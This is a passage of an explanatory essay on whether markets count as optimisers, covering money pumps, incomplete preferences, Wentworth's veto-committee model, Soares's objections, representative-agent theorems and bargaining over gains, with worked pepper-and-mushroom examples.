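# Markets as optimisers: what inexploitable prices show, and who does the searching

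## What it means to call a market an optimiser

A market is a group of people who trade with one another, and its prices are the rates at which they swap one good for another. Prices in large markets are hard to beat, even though nobody in them sees the whole market. Knowledge of what is scarce and who wants it is scattered among the participants, as the economist Friedrich Hayek stressed in the 1940s, and each of them looks after their own affairs. A system that performs this well with nobody in charge invites comparison with an optimiser, something that steers towards outcomes that are good by some standard.

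Artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the comparison because they want to know how a capable system must be structured internally. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, recalls coming to it through the question of what utility function the world's financial markets have. One might expect a market that nobody can exploit to have a utility function. Whether that follows depends on how some terms are defined, and people tend to use them loosely.

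### Preferences, utility and prices

A preference here is a disposition to choose. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she would pay a little to swap coffee for tea. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that she always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If two outcomes have the same number, she is indifferent between them.

A utility function can exist only if preferences are complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is better or the two are equally good. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) gives an example of incomplete preferences: someone who prefers whichever of pepperoni and mushroom pizza he already has, and won't trade either for the other. No assignment of numbers to the two pizzas reproduces his preferences. If one pizza had the higher number, he would trade the other for it, and if the numbers were equal, he would be indifferent and willing to swap in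 either direction for free.

A cycle in the eater's preferences can make him lose something he already has, which a gap of this kind does not do by itself. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap to something he prefers. He starts with cocoa. A dealer offers him coffee for his cocoa and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny, then cocoa for the tea and a penny. He accepts every trade and ends up with cocoa again, three pence poorer. The dealer can repeat this until the man's money runs out. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each of which a system accepts, that leaves it with strictly less than it began with.

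Even if anything that survives competition must be free of money pumps, it need not have a utility function. The pizza eater has no cycle of preferences for a dealer to exploit, yet he has no utility function. Money-pump arguments are also weaker than many people think. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that they are not theorems and that they depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false.

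The last term to define is competitive equilibrium, which an example with two traders helps explain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) gives Alice the utility log₁₀ *p* + log₁₀₀ *m* from *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms, and Bob the utility log₁₀₀ *p* + log₁₀ *m*. Since a logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms and Bob does the reverse. Alice therefore always wants two thirds of her wealth in peppers, and Bob wants one third of his.

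Give each of them 45 peppers and 15 mushrooms, and try a price of 2 peppers per mushroom. Each trader's holdings are then worth 75 peppers. Alice wants 50 peppers and 12.5 mushrooms, so she has 2.5 mushrooms to sell. Bob wants 25 of each, so he is trying to buy 10 mushrooms, and mushrooms run short. At a price of 3, each trader's holdings are worth 90 peppers. Alice wants 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms, Bob wants 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and so she sells exactly the five mushrooms that he wants to buy. That is a competitive equilibrium: prices at which everyone who takes them as given can buy and sell what they want, and supply equals demand. (Soares uses the same price, but a slip in differentiating the logarithms gives him the traders' final proportions the wrong way round. It is Alice who ends up with six peppers to a mushroom, and Bob with one and a half.)

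### What "inexploitable" can mean

A market is called inexploitable if outsiders can't systematically profit from it. The word covers at least three different claims, and any two can be true of a market while the third is false.

Arbitrage is a riskless profit from prices that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose gold costs $2,000 an ounce in one city and $2,010 in another, transport is free, and each morning a coin toss decides whether both prices rise or fall together. Anyone can profit by buying in the cheaper city and selling in the other, even though no observer can predict how the prices will change. Nobody can run a money pump against either city alone, meaning a series of trades that leaves it with the same gold and less money, because each city buys and sells at a single price. But if "the market" means both cities together, the arbitrage is a money pump against it, since the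 cities end up with the same gold and $10 less for each ounce traded. In general, an arbitrage is a money pump against the whole group of traders behind the inconsistent prices, but not necessarily against any smaller group.

Prices can be predictable without being exploitable. Anyone can predict that fresh strawberries will cost more in January than in June, but the fruit won't keep, so nobody can buy in June and sell in January. At any given moment the prices are consistent, and no round of trades leaves the strawberry market poorer. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) likewise separates prices that people can't predict from prices that they can't profit from. Predictability also depends on the observer. A wheat price that a newspaper reader can't predict may be predictable to someone with satellite photographs of the harvest. Writers on AI use "epistemic efficiency" to mean the absence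 of errors that a given observer could predict, and distinguish it from "instrumental efficiency", which concerns the choice of strategies.

A market can also be open to a money pump while its prices look faultless. For example, all trade might pass through a clerk who opens at a price of 100, raises it by 1 after each unit he sells, buys back any quantity at the current price, and then returns to the opening price. A trader buys ten units one at a time, at prices rising from 100 to 109, for a total of 1,045. She then sells all ten back at 110 each, for 1,100. The market has its ten units back but has lost 55. The clerk never had two conflicting prices at the same moment, so there was no arbitrage in the sense above. And if the opening price moves overnight on a coin toss, an observer who sees only the closing prices cannot predict which way it will move.

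So evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. If professional fund managers fail to outguess share prices, that is evidence about what fund managers can predict. It doesn't show that the market lacks cyclic preferences, let alone that it has a utility function.

### Optimisers by outcome and by search

According to *Defining optimization*, an undated page on research into the foundations of agency, optimising systems have no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. In arguments about markets, "optimiser" usually has one of two informal meanings.

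An optimiser by outcome is a system that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whatever goes on inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of this in *Optimization* (2008) and spelled it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure uses the fraction of all possible states that rank at least as high in the system's preference ordering as the state that came about. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

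Alice and Bob's market can be scored with this measure. There are 91 × 31 = 2,821 ways to divide their 90 peppers and 30 mushrooms without cutting any up. Suppose that one division ranks at least as high as another when it is at least as good for both traders. No division except the equilibrium itself ranks at least as high as the equilibrium, so the market scores about 11.5 bits. The division in which Alice gets everything also scores 11.5 bits, because every other division is worse for her. The scores are the same because the ordering leaves most pairs of divisions unranked, and any division that can't be improved for one trader without hurting the other gets the maximum score. Anyone who wants to credit a market with more than this has to name the ordering on which its results rank high.

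Yudkowsky also has a practical test for when it is worth talking about optimisation, which is whether the outcome of a process is easier to predict than its steps. A person playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves, whereas nobody needs to talk about goals to predict a coin that always lands heads. Markets do fairly well on this test, since someone who hears that the harvest has failed can predict higher bread prices without tracking individual bakers. But if gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, then on Yudkowsky's account nobody can interpret the system as optimising while it cycles, and the same would be true of a market that cycled in this way.

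In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) focuses on robustness, whereas Yudkowsky focuses on improbability. For Flint, an optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A tree is a strong example, because it regrows after losing a branch. It has no separate part that optimises the rest.

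For a market to count as an optimiser in Flint's sense, its target would have to be something like "nobody wants to trade any further at the going price", and trading would have to lead there from a wide range of starting points. The target can't be a particular price, because the equilibrium price can change. If a blight destroys half of Alice's mushrooms and half of Bob's, it goes from 3 to 6. The definition of competitive equilibrium guarantees that nobody wants to trade further once the market is there, but not that the market will reach equilibrium again after a shock. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

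Neither author requires an optimiser to have a central mind. Yudkowsky explained in a comment on his essay that he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than just "optimizers" partly because some results are beyond any single person or crew. Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science.

An optimiser by search is a system that generates candidate options internally and picks among them by a criterion it represents. The definition comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who wanted to know when a trained neural network is itself running an optimisation algorithm. They insist that this is a matter of internal structure and not of behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't searching for anything. The person who designed it did the searching.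 (Flint excludes the bottle cap as well, for another reason: water that has escaped shows no tendency to go back in.)

On this definition, no record of good prices could settle whether a market is an optimiser. One would have to examine how the market works and find candidate prices or allocations for the market as a whole, a criterion for scoring them, and a step that selects the best. Traders clearly do something like this for their own portfolios. That makes the traders optimisers, but it leaves open whether the market is one too.

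Neither meaning implies the other. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) argues this with two example programs. A solver for linear programs searches for the best answer to a mathematical problem, but does not tend to push its environment in any direction. A very simple learning agent that only keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation learns to push its environment in a particular direction without searching. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

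An early thread on the forum LessWrong, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, mixes the two meanings. The original poster leaned towards no. One argument was that a market merely organises the optimising power of human intelligence, and perhaps a genuine optimisation process has to be able to work without using another one. A commenter replied that markets do need agent-like participants, but that the system as a whole still produces highly non-random outcomes. The commenter cited theorems in which idealised traders reach a result that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, but called the assumptions behind them ludicrously unrealistic. The poster and the commenter could both be right, because the poster's worry is about who does the searching and the reply is about the outcome.

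Others in the thread used different criteria. One counted water running downhill as an optimisation process. Another wanted an objective function and a search for the best of all possible solutions, objecting that a quantity such as a country's output can keep rising without anything optimising it. A third proposed that a real optimisation process should be "retargetable", meaning that the same mechanism would head towards a different outcome if its goal changed. Water fails that test, but markets seem to pass it, because the same haggling would lead to a different price if Bob lost his taste for mushrooms. One participant noticed how many criteria people were using and suggested that everyone stop using the word.

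### Where the views part

It helps to distinguish four views of markets. Wentworth's original position was that a market resists money pumps but has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its members, which doesn't show in the totals. Soares answered that sufficiently capable traders would make whatever side deals were needed to stop passing up certain gains, and that the market would then act as a single agent. An older view in economics treats prices as part of a distributed calculation that arrives at an allocation no participant could have worked out. The fourth view treats a market as a kind of collective reasoner, with prices as its beliefs.

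These views differ on whether the search takes place in the movement of prices or in traders' minds. Real prices must meet different conditions for each view to hold, so it matters how far they are inexploitable and in which of the three senses. The views also differ on whether a market can choose an overall plan, as an AI optimiser might, or can only accept or refuse the trades it is offered.

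## The view that markets resist money pumps but have no utility function

People who expect capable systems to maximise a utility function usually appeal to some form of selection. Evolution and commercial competition punish systems that waste resources, and systems with cyclic preferences waste them. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth accepts this but sees no particular reason for selection to close the gaps in a system's preferences, or to make its choices independent of how it reached its present state. He argues that a system whose preferences have no cycles but may have gaps looks like a committee in which every member has a veto. His main real-world example is a financial market.

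### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth's pizza eater chooses among four pizzas: plain, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. He will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and a single-topping pizza for the one with both, but he won't swap one single-topping pizza for the other. No dealer can lead him through a series of these swaps back to a pizza he has given up.

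One can number the pizzas so that every arrow leads to a higher number, for instance 0 for plain, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. It predicts every swap the eater makes, but it also predicts that he will give up pepperoni for mushroom, which he won't do.

Suppose a committee of two chooses the pizza. One member cares only whether it has pepperoni, the other only whether it has mushrooms, and either can veto a swap she thinks makes the pizza worse. They agree to add toppings but not to exchange one for another, so a committee offered an exchange keeps the topping it has, as the eater does.

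The construction works for any finite list of outcomes and any preferences without cycles. If the system has no preference between A and B, one numbering that fits the arrows puts A higher and another puts B higher. If each numbering is assigned to a committee member, the two members block swaps between A and B in both directions. Repeating this for every unranked pair produces a committee that agrees to a swap exactly when the system would make it. This committee usually has far more members than necessary. The smallest number needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is 1 if there are no gaps and 2 for the pizza eater.

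A third topping requires a third member. Suppose the eater will always add a topping but will never give one up. For each topping, some member must veto exchanging it for the other two. No member can veto two of these exchanges. A member who prefers pepperoni alone to mushrooms and olives must also prefer it to mushrooms alone, so she would not veto exchanging mushrooms for pepperoni and olives.

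All this concerns outcomes that are certain. Wentworth described the extension to uncertain outcomes as a wide-open problem, but economists had already solved part of it. In the standard theory of choice under risk, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, someone whose preferences between lotteries are complete and meet three other conditions acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped completeness and kept the rest. Preferences must be transitive. They must be continuous, so that a ranking which holds all along a converging series of lotteries also holds in the limit. And they must satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. If the set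 of prizes is compact, as any finite set is, preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a compact set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E(*u*, *p*) ≥ E(*u*, *q*) for every *u* in U,

where E(*u*, *p*) is the expected value of *u* under *p*.

In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) interpret the functions in U as several "rational selves" of one person, who ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if all her selves agree. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) compares her to a coalition of separate people who follow the Pareto rule, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it makes nobody worse off. Evren notes that the coalition may need infinitely many members even when there are only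 finitely many prizes. Without lotteries, by contrast, a finite list of outcomes always has a finite order dimension.

The theorem falls short of what Wentworth wanted. It assumes transitivity and independence instead of deriving them from resistance to exploitation, and its lotteries have odds that everyone accepts, while traders in real markets often disagree about the odds. It also shows only that a system behaves *as if* it had a committee inside. In the comments on his post, Wentworth agreed with a reader that most of the result comes from requiring unanimity, and little from the subagents themselves. The as-if limitation matters less for a market, because its members clearly exist, but it is unclear whether they have vetoes.

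### The wealth distribution as hidden state

A market resembles a committee with vetoes because each trader controls her own goods and, in the simplest models, doesn't care what the others own. We can say that a market accepts an outsider's offer if the traders can share it out, rearranging their own holdings if necessary, so that at least one gains and nobody loses.

Such a market can't fall for a money pump once its members have exhausted the gains from trading with one another. Suppose it accepted a series of offers that left it with fewer goods in total than it had at the start. None of the traders would be worse off. But then they could have given everyone the same final share from their original goods, divided the extra goods among themselves, and all come out ahead without any outsider, which means they had not exhausted the gains from trade.

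The condition about exhausted gains is essential. Two cities with different gold prices have not exhausted their gains from trade, and an arbitrageur can drain money from them while every buyer and seller consents. Members also can't veto every change that makes them poorer. A baker, for example, can't stop his customers from buying cheaper bread from a newcomer. Wentworth's committee is a model of people swapping goods they already own, so it is a worse fit for an economy of people who live off future sales.

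Wentworth attributes the gaps in a market's preferences to hidden state, which he illustrates with a traveller. The traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other if only the city counts, but they are consistent if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are treated as different states. The traveller has no preference between those two states, because no choice open to him leads from one to the other.

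In a market, the wealth distribution plays this role. Two markets can hold the same total goods while different people own them, and the traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. The distribution is "hidden" in the sense that it helps determine which trades the market accepts, whereas peppers and mushrooms are goods an outsider can offer to trade. Outsiders can often still see who owns what, as Wentworth explained in the comments.

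One reader objected that an eater who has neither pizza and must pick one reveals a preference. Wentworth replied that the preferences leave this choice open and that the system's internal workings determine it. If someone offers a market $5,000 for five Apple shares, any combination of shareholders might supply them, and each combination leaves the cash in different hands. The market's total cash and shares are the same in every case, so an outsider notices the difference only when the market's later choices differ.

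### The pepper and mushroom market

Alice and Bob's market can show this. Alice's utility from *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms is 2 ln *p* + ln *m*, and Bob's is ln *p* + 2 ln *m*. Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. A mushroom's value to someone, measured in peppers, is the marginal utility of a mushroom divided by that of a pepper. For Alice this is (1/*m*) ÷ (2/*p*) = *p*/2*m*, and for Bob it is (2/*m*) ÷ (1/*p*) = 2*p*/*m*.

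A mushroom is worth half a pepper if Alice owns nearly everything and two peppers if Bob does. An outsider who offers one pepper for one mushroom will therefore find a seller when Alice is rich but not when Bob is, even though the market holds 100 of each in both cases. No utility function on the totals can account for this, because the sale would require it to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each, and the refusal would require it not to. In general, if Alice has a share *s* of the wealth, the equilibrium price of a mushroom is (2 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) peppers, which is 1 when wealth is divided equally.

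Accepted trades can create such a difference from a single starting point. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rich, so Alice holds two thirds of the peppers and Bob two thirds of the mushrooms. A visitor pays 100 peppers for one mushroom. The market now has 200 peppers and 99 mushrooms, whoever made the sale. If Alice made it, she has about 60% of the wealth and the price of a mushroom settles near 1.8 peppers. If Bob made it, her share is about 34% and the price settles near 2.5. A second visitor who offers two peppers for a mushroom will therefore succeed only if Alice made the earlier sale.

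Adding the price to the description of the market does not, in general, restore a utility function, even though the price reveals the wealth distribution in these cases. Imagine another market, in which Carol owns all 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms and has the utility ln *p* + ln *m*. A mushroom is worth one pepper to her, the same price as when Alice and Bob are equally rich. A visitor offers 300 peppers for 72 mushrooms, all or nothing. Carol ranks baskets by the product of the two quantities, and 400 × 28 is more than 100 × 100, so she accepts. Alice and Bob refuse, because with 400 peppers between them they would need at least 30.5 mushrooms to keep both of them as well off as before, and the deal would leave them only 28. The two markets had the same totals and the same price, and differed only in ownership and tastes.

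In the published version of the example, in Soares's dialogue, the price is 3 peppers per mushroom, and an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Alice accepts when she is rich, and Bob refuses when he is. But Soares calculated their holdings with the wrong derivative (the derivative of log*ᵦ* *x* is 1/(*x* ln *b*), not ln *b*/*x*). With holdings in the correct proportions, both must refuse, because the outsider is offering 2.5 peppers per mushroom and each of them values a mushroom at 3.

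With the holdings as printed, the acceptance and the refusal are both correct, but a mushroom is worth 0.75 peppers to Alice and 12 to Bob, so the market isn't at a common price. The totals don't match either. The market has about 20,000 mushrooms in both cases, but about 30,000 peppers when Alice is rich and about 120,000 when Bob is. A market with an ordinary utility function could accept an offer in one case and refuse it in the other. Wentworth's conclusion still holds because the examples with equal totals establish it without the faulty step.

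### What economists have proved about representative agents

Wentworth wrote that economists call a market's lack of a utility function the "nonexistence of a representative agent". A representative agent is a single imaginary consumer whose choices would reproduce those of the whole market. Economists have proved many results about when one exists, but many of these answer a slightly different question from Wentworth's.

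In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when a group's total demand depends only on prices and its total income, and not on how that income is divided among its members. As Jackson and Yariv (2018) summarise his condition in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, each person's spending on each good must rise in a straight line with income, with the same slope for everyone, so that an extra pound is spent on the same things whoever receives it. People with identical tastes who divide their spending in the same proportions at every income meet the condition. Alice and Bob don't, because Alice spends two thirds of any extra wealth on peppers and Bob spends one third.

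In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, a reader who had searched the economics literature with a colleague reported finding no result general enough to settle whether such markets have a utility function. One paper excluded utility functions of a certain restricted form, and a bounty had turned up nothing better. Gorman's condition gives a broader, though still partial, answer. Suppose that a market has a utility function on its totals, that the function is the same for every wealth distribution, and that it ranks one affordable basket highest for any prices and total income. Then the traders must end up buying that basket however they divide the income, since otherwise they would be refusing offers at the going price that would increase the market's utility. At given prices, total demand would therefore depend only on total income, which is Gorman's requirement. So if wealth can be distributed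 in any way, and traders exhaust their gains from trade, a market that fails Gorman's condition has no such utility function. A fully general result would have to drop the assumption of a single highest-ranked basket and cover markets in which only some wealth distributions can arise.

Jackson and Yariv's own theorem sounds more sweeping. They give each person a utility function V(*x*; *a*), where *x* is what the person gets and *a* is a number for her type, such as her aversion to risk. A representative agent exists, in their sense, if there are weights λ*ᵢ* that add up to 1, with no single person having all the weight, and a type *ā* such that

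Σ λ*ᵢ* V(*xᵢ*; *aᵢ*) = V(Σ λ*ᵢ* *xᵢ*; *ā*)

for every allocation. They prove that this requires V(*x*; *a*) = *c* · *x* + *h*(*a*), so utility must be linear in goods, with everyone valuing each good at the same constant rate. With equal weights it is easy to see why. Taking a pepper from one person and giving it to another leaves the average holding unchanged, so it must leave the sum of utilities unchanged too, and that is possible for all allocations only if a pepper is always worth the same to everyone.

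Logarithmic utilities fail this test, so Alice and Bob have no representative agent of this kind. Two people with Carol's tastes don't have one either, yet their market has a utility function on totals. However they divide their goods, once they have traded with each other, they accept an offer exactly when it raises the product of total peppers and total mushrooms. Jackson and Yariv also require the utility function to come from the same family as the members' own and to equal the weighted average of the members' utilities. In their opening example, people with different but constant degrees of relative risk aversion share one payout. The average of these people's utilities doesn't have constant relative risk aversion, but it is still a utility function.

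*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman 1992) looks at choices rather than the form of the utility function. Even if every member of a group chooses consistently, the group's total purchases can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. This follows from the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem about total demand. The group may pick basket *x* when it could have had *y*, and on another occasion pick *y* when it could have had *x*. That pattern in one person would suggest preferences a dealer could exploit, but it can arise in a market because a change in prices has made some members richer and others poorer, and the members' vetoes still protect them from the dealer. Kirman and a co-author proved in 1986 that total demand can be just as badly behaved even when everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

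Finding a consumer who buys what the market buys doesn't establish the market's preferences either. Kirman mentions one of the few cases in which such a consumer exists, where each person spends in the same proportions at every income and income shares are fixed. If Alice and Bob always have equal incomes, they spend half of their joint income on peppers and half on mushrooms, whatever the prices, and so does Carol. She therefore represents them, but she would sell 72 mushrooms for 300 peppers when they would not. Kirman reports a more extreme example, by Michael Jerison, in which the representative prefers situation *a* to *b* while everyone represented strictly prefers *b*.

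The representative may also have to change when circumstances do. Kirman cites a model in which regulators introduce margin requirements, which limit how far investors can trade on borrowed money, and the new rules affect only some traders. A single imaginary investor would make the same choices as the whole market before the change, but a different one is needed afterwards, so using the original to forecast the policy's effect would give the wrong answer.

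Differences between people can also make a market better behaved. Kirman describes work by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently varied tastes give total demand a unique and stable equilibrium, even if the only rational thing individuals do is stay within their budgets. In the limit, the economy behaves like one consumer with a neat utility function, although Kirman doesn't think this consumer meaningfully represents the people. A market could therefore behave as though it had a utility function even if none of its members has one. So whether a particular market has a utility function depends on who is in it. This is compatible with Wentworth's claim, which is only that markets in general lack one.

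### Whether the market has preferences over who owns what

Soares objects that all of this concerns the wrong outcomes. He says a market would naturally have preferences over complete assignments of goods to people, and that nobody claimed a group of people with preferences over peppers and mushrooms must itself have preferences over *total* peppers and mushrooms. If "Alice has 90 peppers" and "Bob has 90 peppers" are different outcomes, treating them differently is consistent, and the wealth distribution is no longer hidden.

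He is right that this removes the apparent contradiction. An offer to the market with a rich Alice and the same offer to the market with a rich Bob now start from different outcomes, so accepting one and refusing the other is consistent. But the preferences still have gaps, because the traders unanimously prefer one assignment to another only if someone gains and nobody loses. If Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, the new assignment is neither better nor worse than the old one. A utility function has to rank the two or count them as equally good, which requires a rate at which Bob's gains make up for Alice's losses.

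Economics appears to provide a utility function for markets. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes a 1960 theorem of Takashi Negishi, which states that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from a little more money. On this account, the weights determine how the market trades one person's utility off against another's.

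The weights are easy to find for Alice and Bob. At given prices, each of them gets a utility of 3 ln *W* plus a constant from wealth *W*, so the marginal utility of wealth is 3/*W*, and the Negishi weight is proportional to *W*. If Alice has a share *s* of the wealth, the equilibrium maximises

*s* (2 ln *p*_A + ln *m*_A) + (1 − *s*) (ln *p*_B + 2 ln *m*_B),

where the subscripts mark what each of them holds. The market counts people in proportion to how rich they are. As Equitable Growth put it, those with the least need for goods get the greatest weight.

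The problem is that *s* was supposed to be hidden. Suppose Alice has 90% of the wealth. If the market maximised a utility function that gave her and Bob equal weights, it would move goods from Alice to Bob, because that function rates a more equal division higher. Real markets don't do this, since Alice would refuse. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the current division comes out best. But if the two were equally rich, those same weights would favour taking goods from Bob and giving them to Alice, and Bob would refuse. Each wealth distribution therefore needs its own weights. Similarly, the pizza eater prefers pepperoni when he has pepperoni and mushroom when he has mushroom.

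The market's own trades also shift the weights. When the eccentric visitor overpaid for a mushroom, Alice's weight went from 0.5 to about 0.6 if she was the seller, and to about 0.34 if Bob was. A utility function, in the sense that matters here, assigns each outcome a fixed number by which the system chooses, so a system whose numbers depend on which member made the last sale doesn't have one.

The mathematics also gives no reason to prefer particular weights. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) defines a function that equals the weighted sum of consumers' utilities minus the weighted sum of what they could achieve at given prices. For any weights, the function is zero at the matching equilibrium and negative everywhere else. People's initial holdings determine which weights apply, and economists normally describe an economy by those holdings rather than by weights. When utilities are concave,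 every allocation that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum. So the fact that an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum shows little more than that it is efficient in this sense.

Finance theorists often describe the equilibrium of a varied group of traders by solving the problem of a single representative trader, which is enough for some purposes. *On aggregation and representative agent equilibria* (Jarrow and Larsson, 2018) studies when this is possible, including in markets where people have different beliefs or face limits on what they can trade. But Kirman warns that a consumer constructed to fit one equilibrium matches the market only at that equilibrium, and will generally stop matching it after a change in policy.

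The reply does succeed if the weights stay fixed. Traders could fix them by agreeing in advance to insure one another against every later shift in wealth, so that a lucky sale would not change anyone's weight. Soares expects sufficiently capable traders to make roughly this kind of contract.

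## The view that capable traders would turn a market into a single agent

Alice and Bob would both gain from signing such a contract. Suppose again that they are equally rich and own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them, and that the eccentric visitor is coming to pay 100 peppers for one mushroom. A coin toss will decide which of them he meets. Without a contract, Alice will end up with about 60% of the wealth if he meets her and about 34% if he meets Bob. Suppose they agree instead that whoever meets him will give the other enough to leave Alice with 47% in either case. Alice's expected utility rises from 12.98 to 13.12, and Bob's rises from 12.67 to 12.73.

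They could also promise to keep that split after every later trade and to accept any offer that raises the weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 0.47 and 0.53. The market would then maximise 1.47 ln *P* + 1.53 ln *M*, where *P* and *M* are its total peppers and mushrooms, and who made the last sale would no longer matter. With the split fixed, Alice's own utility rises and falls with 2 ln *P* + ln *M*. The promise has to be binding because she will dislike some of the trades it requires.

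Wentworth at first denied that traders would reach agreements like this, but Soares later changed his mind.

### Taking certain gains

Their dialogue starts from the point that a system can avoid money pumps by refusing every trade, but may do badly as a result. Wentworth's example is a system that refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have gained it a mushroom. Such a system passes up certain gains, meaning that it refuses trades that together would leave it better off. They agree that a system must avoid this as well as money pumps to have a utility function. Wentworth argued that a group can pass up certain gains even when none of its members would.

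His test case involves two offers. The first would give Bob two mushrooms and take a pepper from Alice. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market takes neither. Soares replies that in real life they would accept both, which would leave Alice two peppers up and Bob where he started, and then Alice would give Bob a pepper. Each would then be a pepper ahead, and Soares sees no reason why either should settle for less.

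Alice and Bob don't need to know that both offers are coming. Suppose a mushroom is worth *r* peppers at the going price. The mushroom offer gives Bob two extra mushrooms, worth 2*r* peppers, so he can repay Alice for her lost pepper and still gain whenever *r* is more than a half. The pepper offer gives Alice three extra peppers, so she can compensate Bob for his two lost mushrooms and still gain whenever *r* is less than one and a half. At any price, at least one of the offers is therefore worth taking on its own. At the dialogue's price of 3, they should take the mushroom offer and refuse the pepper offer, which leaves them five peppers better off at market value, compared with two if they accept both. In Wentworth's version, they are stopped by the lack of compensation, not by the difference in their tastes.

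Wentworth pointed out that Soares was assuming side trades at prices other than the market's. Soares agreed, and said traders would fight to establish channels for such trades. He also thinks they would coordinate without them. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. On heads, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and on tails it is the other way round. If each vetoes any offer that costs them money, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

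Once the coin has landed, though, the loser can save a dollar by using her veto. A court could hold her to the agreement, but Soares relies instead on "logical decision theory", a family of theories. Roughly, someone who follows one asks which way of deciding is best to have, then decides that way even when doing so leaves her worse off. The loser pays her dollar because she would never have had an even chance of a million if she were the kind of person who wouldn't pay. Soares says that Wentworth's supposed theorem holds only for the rational agents of economics textbooks, who use a worse theory. The loser is tempted by only a dollar, but in the contract that opened this section, Alice may have to hand over a large part of what the visitor paid her. Without a court, that agreement holds only if the traders reason as Soares describes and each knows that the other does.

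### Dividing the gains

Someone also has to decide how to split the two spare peppers. Wentworth objected that the traders' utility functions can't settle this, because their units are arbitrary. If Alice and Bob tried to maximise the sum of their utilities, Bob could tip the result in his favour by multiplying all his utilities by ten. Soares accepts this and says one also needs to know what each trader thinks is fair, though he doesn't expect that to be much of an extra burden. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He suggests that the natural fair point in that game gives each player a utility halfway between their best and worst deals, and this point stays the same if the units change.

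If Alice and Bob care equally about every extra pepper, the halfway rule gives them one each. If each extra pepper matters less than the last, the rule can leave some undivided. Suppose each trader's utility is the square root of the number of peppers gained. The best deal for either trader is to get both peppers, which is worth √2. Half a pepper is worth half that, so the rule gives each trader half a pepper and leaves a whole one undivided. Scaling up both shares until nothing is left would fix this, but there are other fixes, and traders may disagree about which is fair.

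If Alice and Bob each sincerely believe that they deserve one and a half of the two peppers, there may be no deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, which is about bargaining between AI systems, advises against relying on what bargainers would consider "exploitative". It recommends asking what they would believe about one another, and which commitments they would expect to have good consequences. By that standard, Soares still needs to explain where the shared sense of fairness comes from. A trader who expects others to give way has a reason to commit to a high demand. Two traders who both think like this can lose the whole gain from trade, and being cleverer doesn't obviously help them avoid that.

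### A contract with a coin toss in it

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell worked out a version of Soares's argument that involves no side payments. By then Wentworth had accepted that his earlier model went wrong because it let people swap goods but not make contracts.

John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change to it. David's utility is 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's is 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John won't let them swap mushroom for anchovy, and David won't let them swap anchovy for pepperoni. If those are the only swaps offered, they can be stuck with mushroom.

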